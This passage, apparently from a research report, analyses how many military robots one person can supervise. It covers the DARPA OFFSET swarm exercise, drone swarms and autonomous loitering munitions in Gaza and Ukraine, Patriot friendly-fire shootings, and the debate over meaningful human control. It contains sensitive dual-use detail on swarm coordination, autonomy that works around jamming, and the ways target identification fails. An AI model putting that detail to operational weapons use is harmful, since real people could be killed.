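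On 18 November, both commanders worked at the same time, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area. Many of the vehicles did not launch, and the network failed again. Near the end, one commander ordered five drones to attack a fortified target that required several robots to act together, but only one took off.

These accounts are good evidence that one person can launch and redirect dozens of robots, and about 100 if some are virtual, but much weaker evidence that the swarm could then finish a mission. Oregon State University says that Adams and her colleagues deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, which can be right only if the figure includes virtual vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) puts the team's entire fleet for the final exercise at 183 real vehicles, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air.

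### Overload when the automation failed

The longest overload of the exercise, on 17 November, came when hardly any robots were moving. The commander was trying to issue orders through a failing system while talking to colleagues about what was wrong. Workload in that shift therefore depended more on how much the commander had to do by hand than on the number of robots.

Both commanders said that choosing robots one by one was hard work. In one of the first shifts that mixed real and virtual robots, the automatic system would assign either kind to a task, so one commander had to pick out only the virtual ones. The commander knew that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area and described feeling "red lined". The same commander recalled that the vehicles' reported positions were once at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." In the fan-out formula, the automation's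 failure raised the interaction time for every robot at once.

Crowding had a similar effect. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* explains that DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small and the launch time short to make the teams deal with the logistics of a large swarm. Robots blocked each other's paths after a mass launch, but usually sorted this out themselves if the commander waited. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander instead issued extra orders to clear the area, and his workload went up. A commander under fire might also intervene instead of waiting.

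Adding a second commander on 18 November halved the number of robots per person but helped one commander more than the other. They divided the town into east and west. The commander who wore the sensors was never overloaded and said the arrangement lowered his workload. The other, who also ran the mission plan, felt it raised his, because they had to talk more and it was hard to tell which of them had caused something near the boundary.

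### Which stressors the exercise included

OFFSET exposed its operators to stressors from all three of Hepworth and colleagues' groups (physical, psychological and social), but it left out important parts of each group. It was still much closer to real operations than the seven-minute simulator missions in a quiet meeting room.

| Stressor | What happened in the 2021 exercise | What was missing |
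|---|---|---|
| Loss of robots | Radio beacons disabled robots that came too close, and others crashed | Permanent losses to enemy fire, since a "medic" could revive disabled robots |
| Loss of communications | Buildings blocked signals, and the network repeatedly failed | An enemy who chose when to jam |
| Weather | Freezing temperatures on some days, and gusts of 45 km/h | Rain, which sent one day's shifts indoors |
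| Fatigue | Days averaging 13.5 hours at the site, seven days a week | Nights without sleep, and injuries |
| Social pressure | Visitors watched, and colleagues interrupted with questions and new tasks | Deaths among the team |
| Identifying targets | Cameras read printed codes that stood for people and objects | Camouflage, decoys and real civilians |

The printed codes matter most for any conclusion about weapons. A robot that read a code correctly could look up whether it stood for an enemy, a non-combatant or a bomb. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would probably make more mistakes, which could add to the commander's workload. Video from the robots might help catch those mistakes, but in earlier exercises the team found live video of little use because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots were often out of contact.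 Robots inside buildings could not send any video.

The communications failures were unintentional, but their effects were realistic. The Raytheon team's robots needed a clear line of sight to a base station, so they regularly lost contact among the buildings. Northrop Grumman had started with a similar arrangement, found large dead zones among the concrete buildings, and switched to a network in which robots relay one another's messages. That helps when a wall blocks the signal, but a jammer covering the whole area could still cut off every robot.

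### Claims from 2026

According to an unverified official claim, one person supervised three strike drones in a US live-fire test. That ratio is hardly comparable to Northrop Grumman's 174 per person, because most of the 174 were looking for printed codes, and a mistake there only wasted time. Supervising drones that carry live munitions means checking targets, and each one takes attention. A live-fire test involves real explosives and the caution that goes with them, but no enemy who shoots back and, if the range is properly cleared, no civilians.

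The US is also running the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a competition for software to coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles, from January to November 2026. Its results will be useful evidence if the organisers report how many people supported each operator and what happened when communication links failed. Until then, the challenge mainly shows that the US military still wants more robots per person and does not consider the problem solved.

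Companies can already report larger teams in simulation. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system built by their company, MSBAI, that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Software trained on data proposes actions, and a separate set of fixed rules can block any important action that would break a hard limit. That design could keep robots within those limits while their supervisor is busy elsewhere. But the company's result is unverified, and it may not carry over to real aircraft, since OFFSET's virtual robots ran smoothly on days when the real ones could not take off.

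China claims that a single command vehicle in its Atlas system can control 96 drones. This claim is also unverified, and it gives the number of drones per vehicle, not per person. The ratio is 96 drones per person if one operator directs them all, but 24 if four people share the work, which is slightly below the ratio the Naval Postgraduate School's team of two achieved a decade earlier. A demonstration staged by the system's owner is also likely to leave out jamming and losses, so it probably doesn't show how many of the 96 a crew could still direct in a war.

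## Use in war since 2021

Most drone operators in combat still fly one drone at a time. The highest credible figure for attack drones under one operator in combat is eight. One operator directed 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell, but the targets there were printed codes and there was no shooting.

### Israel's swarm in Gaza

Israel says it used a drone swarm in combat during its 11-day campaign against Hamas in Gaza in May 2021, and most writers treat this as the first such use. The company that flew the drones made more than 30 sorties, according to its commander, whom the army identified only as Major "Mem". UAS Vision quotes him as saying that the swarms gathered intelligence and helped other drones attack. He described the campaign as more of a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

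Other accounts differ on whether the swarm itself attacked anything. Legal Insurrection, citing The Times of Israel, reports that each quadcopter watched its own patch of southern Gaza and that other aircraft or ground units struck any launch site that came into view, so in this account the drones had no freedom to attack. Daily Alert (2021), summarising an article from the magazine Defense Update, reports that the swarm unit sought out and destroyed dozens of hidden targets, in which case the drones may have had a lot of freedom to attack. Daily Alert also dates the first use to 6 May, four days before the campaign began.

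RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* acknowledges that little is known about the event but still states that the drones made collective decisions. None of these accounts gives the number of drones or of people directing them, so the ratio of drones to people is unknown. The Israeli military appears to have said nothing about swarms since, according to *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. Some experts suspect technical problems, but the military might also stay quiet about a weapon that worked well.

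### Swarmer's three drones and three people

More is known about Ukraine, where a military officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times. He usually flew three drones with it and said that others had flown up to eight.

A typical mission uses one scout drone and two small bombers against a Russian trench. The operator gives the drones an area to search and the command to attack. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when.

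The officer's description is less clear about when the operator gives the command. If he gives it after the scout has found the trench, he has approved a particular target, but if he gives it before launch, he has approved anything in the area that the drones take for an enemy position. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the operator looks at what the drones have found and confirms the target. They help develop Swarmer's systems, so they know how the software works but also have a commercial reason to describe it reassuringly.

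Three people run such a mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said it would take nine without the software. There are therefore three drones per operator but only one per person directing the mission, up from one third without the software. The gain is valuable for a country short of soldiers, but these ratios leave out everyone who supports the flight. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* lists drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering supporting each Ukrainian operator.

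Ground robots can need even more people for each job. Russian and Ukrainian units often fly a drone overhead to guide a ground vehicle to its target, according to a source quoted by Defense One (2025). If each machine has its own operator, there is still one robot per person, but delivering one load takes two people.

Fink and Westlake say Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This seems to contradict Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, head of electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, who said in July that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet" (quoted in Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). RUSI also says nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

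The disagreement is partly about what counts as swarming. Pavlenko defines it as drones coordinating a strike without an operator's involvement. If Swarmer's operators confirm every target, as Fink and Westlake say, their missions don't meet his definition. Fink and Westlake don't say how many of the 100,000 missions involved more than one drone. The total averages about 3,300 missions a month, a small number for a country that was using up more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

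Swarming also has practical drawbacks. At one stage Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Swarm drones are also more expensive. Andrii Chulyk, the head of Sine Engineering, estimated in Euromaidan Press that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A night-flying drone with a pilot and automatic target lock costs about $700. An army that used swarms so that it needed fewer pilots per drone would therefore spend $3,900 to $6,900 more on each attack in which it lost a group of three.

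### Pasika and the cargo drones

Sine Engineering's own system, Pasika ("apiary"), leaves the choice of target more clearly to the operator. He marks areas on a map and launches the drones together or one after another. The drones fly there on their own, avoid each other and circle until he gives them targets. He can switch between their cameras, and once he chooses a target, guidance software from another company can steer the drone into it. *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Hambling, 2025) reports that Sine's founders insist Pasika is not an autonomous swarm.

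A circling drone has a long neglect time because it has nothing to decide until the operator comes back to it. While it waits its turn, it mainly uses up battery power. When an assault comes, several drones are already overhead and the operator can send them in quick succession. According to an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, a National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud found Pasika very effective against massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop. His account is better evidence than the maker's, although he is only one user and the article does not give the number of drones he flew.

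Sine claims that Pasika makes operations three to five times more efficient than ordinary piloting, but does not say what it measured. It also says that hundreds of military units use its systems, but that figure covers all the company's equipment, not only Pasika. Hambling notes that Pasika's users so far fly only small numbers of drones at once.

Pasika can also send bombers to attack buildings and firing positions that somebody located earlier. A person still chooses the target, but may do so hours before the bomb falls and may not know who is there by then.

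The newest official report, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), describes a cargo delivery system in which the operator marks an area, software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator flies each drone by hand only in the last few minutes. The ministry says the system helped one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its deliveries within a month. It doesn't give the number of deliveries or of drones per operator, or say whether the battalion also received more drones. Cargo delivery is a sensible place to increase the number of drones per operator, since nobody has to identify an enemy.

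| System | Drones per operator in combat | What the machine decides | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Usually 3, reportedly up to 8 | Route, timing and which drone bombs | The search area and the command to attack |
| Pasika | "Small numbers" | Route and spacing | Each target |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5, striking in turn | The flight there and back | Each strike, lined up by hand |
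| Cargo groups | Not published | Routes and most of the flight | The destination and the last few minutes |
| Single drone with target lock | 1 | Steering in the final approach | The target |
| V2U without a modem | Nobody directs it in flight | Search, target and attack | Where to send it and what to train it to recognise |

### Why jamming raises autonomy at one drone per pilot

As Molloy describes, jamming has led drone makers to add guidance that lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link to its operator. The link tends to be weakest near the target, where the enemy has jammers and where hills, trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, so it often fails in the last seconds of an otherwise successful flight.

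Russia has added automatic target tracking to the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the operator picks a target and locks on to it. An onboard computer then follows that shape in the camera picture and corrects the drone's course, even if the radio link is lost. The software does not identify the shape as, for example, a tank or a tractor. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", says in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking* that the tracking is mainly meant to hit distant targets when the drone loses radio contact near the ground.

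There is still one drone per person, and the person still chooses the target, but he can't call off the attack once the link fails. If it fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can stop the drone for 25 seconds, even if a civilian walks up to the target. The drone gains very little choice, since it can only follow one shape, but the person loses the power to stop it. Hepworth and colleagues' claim does not separate these two effects.

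This limited autonomy is probably far more common in the war than swarming. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has it. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine, too, mostly uses AI for single functions such as navigation or tracking, and seldom for the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

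Armies can also beat jamming without giving the drone more autonomy. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, so the pilot stays in control until impact. However, the cable adds weight, and Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) notes that it limits each operator to one drone.

A ground robot's autonomy depends on its surroundings. The Ukrainian firm DevDroid lets its robots cross only short stretches without a link to the operator, who then takes over again. According to Euromaidan Press, this is because the cratered, unmarked dirt roads near the front are very unlike marked highways.

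### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U attack drone, which first appeared in combat in February 2025, goes much further in responding to jamming. Ukraine's military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms. The first versions also had a mobile-network modem, which let an operator fly them manually.

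According to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov later reported at least three V2Us with no modem. A jammer has no link to cut on these drones, but the people who launched them can't call them back. Nobody directs them in flight, so they have no robot-to-human ratio, however many are in the air.

In February 2026 Beskrestnov photographed a modem from another V2U. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) explains that modems of this type relay messages from drone to drone and can carry an operator's commands. So Russia has not moved steadily towards less contact between drones and their operators. It may have wanted to regain control or live video, or it may be fitting the same modem to all its drones.

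V2Us reportedly fly in groups of two to seven. The Straits Times describes a system in which the colour of each drone's wings sets its place in the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target, an orange one the next most important, and so on. If the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it takes over the red drone's target.

This method can fail when a drone loses sight of the one ahead. Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones approach four targets in that order, and smoke hides the red drone from the orange one. The orange drone may act as though it were first in line and attack the red drone's target. Yellow, following orange, then attacks the second target and green the third. Two drones hit the first target and none hits the fourth. Each drone has followed its rule, and without a modem no operator can correct the sequence.

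The colour order may be partly a guess. CSIS says only that the markings might help the drones recognise one another and fly in formation, and calls this an unconfirmed inference. Calibre Defence describes an attack by seven V2Us in May 2025 but mentions coloured markings on only one of them.

That attack, on the village of Velykyi Burluk, is the best-known evidence that V2Us choose targets as a group. Beskrestnov said the drones detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS adds that they had left a planned mission. If so, the software either mistook civilians for soldiers or, as Long War Journal suggests, treated civilian vehicles as targets because troops use them too.

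But V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, so a person could have directed the attack in May. An observer on the ground cannot know what mission the Russians had planned. The attack shows that several V2Us can strike together, but it is weak evidence that their software, rather than a person, made that decision.

### Large attacks with many operators or none

An attack that uses many drones does not necessarily have a high ratio of drones to people. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones at Russian bomber bases from trucks parked nearby. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, operators piloted the drones remotely with some help from onboard software. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says the drones did not act as a swarm and attributes the attack's success to 18 months of planning.

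Russia's raids with hundreds of long-range Shahed drones need few pilots because most of the drones follow routes programmed before launch. Pavlenko said the drones do not arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react. He also said Russia struggles to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at once.

Another Ukrainian expert, Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, claims in RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026) that Russian drones now change their routes in flight. He and Pavlenko could both be right, since an operator, rather than onboard software, can choose a new route and send it over a mesh network. Russian commentators described a Ukrainian attack with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a part. Nobody has published how many operators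 took part.

### How units reorganised

Israel built its swarm unit by converting a paratrooper mortar company into a "seek-and-destroy" company, according to Defense Update. The soldiers had previously fired at targets that others found, but now they had drones to find targets themselves.

Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). These robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, mostly supply runs, up from 7,511 in January.

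Software is changing the work of aerial drone crews. In Swarmer's missions, a planner makes decisions before take-off that pilots used to make in flight. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, wants interceptor operators to supervise several drones instead of piloting one. It told Kyiv Post that central control of several drones is closer to use in battle than coordination among the drones themselves (*Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*).

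People apparently still formally approve strikes, but the machines now determine when to attack and which drone does it. Swarmer says a human makes the final decision to fire, but the Wall Street Journal's account doesn't specify which of the three crew members that is, or whether an officer above them has to agree. In the Russian manufacturer ZALA's attack system, a ground station crew selects the target and sends its position and picture to the attack drone.

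Ukraine has moved the checking of strike results up the chain of command and now lets front-line units choose some of their own robots. Units record their hits on video in a military system called Delta, and Brave1 verifies them. Each verified hit earns the unit points that it can exchange for drones and other equipment.

Both armies now also hunt drone crews. The Irish Times' *Can Ukraine break the deadlock at the front?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian method that cuts Russian supply lines and destroys the drone teams before sending in tanks accompanied by drones. Ukraine says an attack of this kind in late August helped it retake about 80 square miles. The threat to crews gives commanders a reason to be careful about assigning many drones to each operator. A force with one operator for every five drones has fewer people to protect, but each operator killed leaves five drones unsupervised.

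### Results in 2026 and what the reports leave out

Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 27 October 2026 that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. In September, the General Staff attributed 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or 71%, to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The two figures are consistent, but both come from one side in the war. Neither separates casualties caused by pilots with one drone from those caused by operators with several, so they can't be used to determine whether more drones per operator gives better results.

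The points system probably makes it harder to claim a false hit, because units have to supply video. It also gives them a reason to report successes but not failures. Suppose one pilot sends out five bombers, hits two targets and loses the other three, while another pilot hits one target with one drone. If the targets are of equal value, the first pilot earns more points, although only 40% of his drones succeeded. A researcher comparing the two ways of working would also need records of the failures.

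Much of the rest is secret. Sine says it can't share user feedback for security reasons, so outsiders must rely on Sine, which sells the system, for reports of whether users are satisfied. Evidence about Russian drones comes largely from wrecks, which over-represent drones that failed or that Ukrainian defenders brought down. A wreck can show whether the drone had a modem, and therefore whether someone could have directed it by radio, but not whether anyone did.

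## Accidents with automated weapons and uncrewed vehicles

Accident inquiries reveal things that armies at war usually keep secret. After a fatal mistake, investigators can question the crew and read the data recorders to work out what the machine did, what people knew and how long they had to respond. Inquiries can also show how people acted when they believed they were about to die, which simulators cannot. In the best-documented case, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

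A Patriot battery is a crewed system with a radar, several missile launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch screens. The shootings therefore provide little evidence about what happens when each person controls many robots. They are a better test of the rest of Hepworth and colleagues' claim, which concerns what happens when people delegate a complex decision to a machine and then supervise it under stress.

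An automated system can do more than anyone intended, stop working, or make a mistake that people approve. Inquiries often fail to distinguish these outcomes because they look for somebody to blame. McCarthy (2013) explains in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that many analyses stop at the operator's error because it is hard to find the event that led to it.

### The Tornado

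On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado bombers were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. Their equipment signalled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

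The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry and lists several safeguards that should have prevented the accident.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes |
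| Classification by flight path | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The route home | The planners had not allowed for where the Patriots were and where they could fire |
| The crew's judgement | The crew had about a minute, and their training told them to trust the system |

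The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, using the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The battery could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The lack of a direct link did not stop the crew from controlling their own weapon, but it limited their view of the airspace. The inquiry thought that a better view would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

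Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The inquiry's figure of one minute is probably the best, because the inquiry had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification as a missile to its destruction, which may be compatible with the inquiry's figure because it includes the interceptor's flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, which is harder to reconcile.

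If the crew had waited a little longer before firing, they probably would not have shot down the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

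According to the British account, the crew approved the machine's error, but it is less clear how actively they did so. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must consent to each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto shots. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew may have approved the shot only by not objecting.

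### The F/A-18

A precaution that commanders took after a Patriot shot down the Tornado helped cause the next shooting. They wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from the Karbala area. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command post, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

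The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

According to Central Command's summary, however, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station based partly on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's version. Hawley's version is also more specific, and a short official summary might easily describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. If Hawley is right, the machine followed its settings but went beyond what the tactical director intended, because he had unknowingly given it the freedom to fire.

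The sources also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command says the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that Patriot radars operating close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. In that case, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the presence of two radars may have helped create the false missile. Likewise, when reports from five robots with shared software and sensor data match, the operator may be seeing one mistake repeated five times.

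The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the interceptors had launched before anyone checked.

The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting permission usually takes too long against a ballistic missile, so Hawley considers that this overcorrection took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

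### Training crews to trust the system

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, later led the Army's study of why its Patriot operators had not been more vigilant. He had worked on the system since the late 1970s and was not surprised by the shootings.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly full automation was reasonable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and targets are harder to identify. Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's original guidance was not to use it.

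That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and believed it had worked very well. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about relying on automation in air defence, but the Army did not act on it and instead reduced the crews' experience and training. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misidentified what it was tracking, but operator training did not cover this.

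By 2003, according to Hawley, the culture in Patriot units was "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army considered crews ready for combat once they could perform fixed drills well. Its own board of inquiry later called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army had taught these crews to rely on the software too much, whereas people in the laboratory experiments on over-trust usually came to do so on their own.

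Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The two soldiers at the screens had the authority to question Patriot's classification, but they had not learned when or how to do so. In practice, Patriot therefore had more autonomy than an organisation chart would suggest.

Trusting the system was especially dangerous because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary of an official review of Patriot's performance, compares about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft with nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on one flight in 1,000. It would produce 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so a crew that fired at every missile symbol would be wrong 82% of the time. At a hypothetical rate of one mistake in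 10,000 flights, there would still be about four false missiles. Trusting the system can be sensible during a heavy missile attack, when a larger share of the missile symbols are real.

*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators probably could not have reduced the danger much, because they had so little time and information. It puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the manufacturer, developed the software. Soldiers tried the system only near the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley makes much the same criticism but puts more weight on training.

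Some crews did overrule the system. Riggs reports that another battery, about 100 miles behind the one that fired, nearly shot down the other F/A-18. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the crew of the battery from the fatal incident saw 15 missiles on its screen at once while out of contact with the command post. The crew had authority to fire but did not trust the display. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

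If these accounts are accurate, *Machine Failing* is too pessimistic about operators. Both crews still had imperfect software, but one had more time and the other had just learned how badly it could fail. They could have learned this earlier. According to an Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told some Patriot units in Kuwait.

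The Army added checks on the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. It also accepted that two people in a van were not enough to make firing decisions, and tested a larger command post to take over those decisions. The larger post would need more people per weapon, whereas armed forces want robots to reduce that number.

The changes did not fully solve the problem. In a test of new Patriot software in 2006, crews again made too many simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script. He does not want to abandon automation, though, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to control every shot. None of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 caused damage or deaths, which supports his view.

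### When more time does not help

The Patriot crews had only seconds or minutes. Two accidents aboard American cruisers suggest that giving supervisors more time is not enough.

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar. Several crew members had wrongly reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. According to *Machine Failing*, one possible explanation is that the ship's combat system, Aegis, gave the airliner a new track number and transferred the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have got information about the Navy aircraft. Another explanation is that somebody misread the airliner's decreasing distance as decreasing altitude.

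If the number did change, the software should have alerted the crew. The crew asked for more information rather than blindly approving a recommendation from the machine, but the answer made their mistake worse. An extra minute would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the number.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group, and the jet's two crew members ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. One of the ship's missiles also came close to a second friendly aircraft, according to Task & Purpose. Investigators called the incident preventable and said that physical and psychological factors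 may have made it harder for the sailors to understand what was happening.

This makes the Army's treatment of the tactical director look harsh. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the engagement after the launch, but does not say whether the Army did so. Central Command's spokeswoman had said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. The power to abort a missile in flight is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the officer has to realise within moments that firing was a mistake.

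### Machines that strayed or stopped

Automated weapons can cause deaths by failing to act as well as by acting when they should not. Patriot's deadliest failure came in 1991, when it did not intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

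Uncrewed aircraft can also stray into areas where they aren't meant to fly. In August 2010, a Fire Scout robotic helicopter that the US Navy was testing in Maryland lost its link to its operators and flew into restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control. The Navy said a software fault had kept the helicopter from following its preset procedure for a lost link.

The Fire Scout did something people had not intended, but that hardly amounts to greater freedom to choose. As far as is publicly known, no software compared the alternatives and selected Washington. The earlier comparison of lost-link behaviours assumed that the chosen behaviour would work, and here it did not. A commander who had carefully limited the helicopter's discretion would have faced the same problem, because the fault affected the limit itself.

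Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California and another ran into it. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat pulling it. Reuters' sources blamed both software failures and human error. There is much less public evidence about these incidents than about the Tornado, so it is hard to tell how much the boats' software contributed.

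The collision shows how a failure that is harmless to one boat can endanger another. A shared satellite link could make this worse, because losing it could strand many boats at once, as a jammer can strand many drones.

### Why there is no accident rate

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (18%) were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25% (three of 12) because it includes an incident in which a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. That was a serious failure of identification, but the battery did not fire.

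Two shootings in 41,000 coalition flights come to about one in 20,000. Both this figure and the 18% are correct, but the first is useful to a pilot wondering whether he will get home, while a commander deciding whether to believe a missile symbol needs something closer to the second. Neither would apply to a different war with more enemy missiles, fewer friendly aircraft or new software.

Near misses would provide more data, but armed forces rarely publish them. Riggs and his television crew happened to be in a Patriot command post in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting, "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the crew they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Investigators also could not accurately reconstruct how the battalion shot down and killed Lieutenant White, because its data recorders were not working that night.

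Successes are even less visible. An operator who ignores a false missile warning may log it, but no board of inquiry investigates. The public record therefore includes the crews who trusted the machine when it was wrong, but very few of those who caught its mistakes. To calculate a useful rate, an army would have to record both, along with every time a person overruled the machine when it was right.

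## Human control or human command: doctrine, law and responsibility

A crew can catch a machine's mistake only if the crew knows enough and has enough time. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have tried to turn this into a general requirement for weapons, which they call meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues think the requirement doesn't suit armed forces and want to replace it with meaningful human command, in which a person sets the purpose and the limits and the machine works within them without continuous supervision. The choice affects how many robots a force can give each person, because controlling each robot takes some of that person's time, while a single order can command a whole group.

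### The four elements of meaningful human control

Nobody has produced a definition that everyone accepts. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) found four elements that existing definitions have in common:

1. Operators have enough training and experience to make informed decisions about the weapon, and it gives them clear and reliable information.
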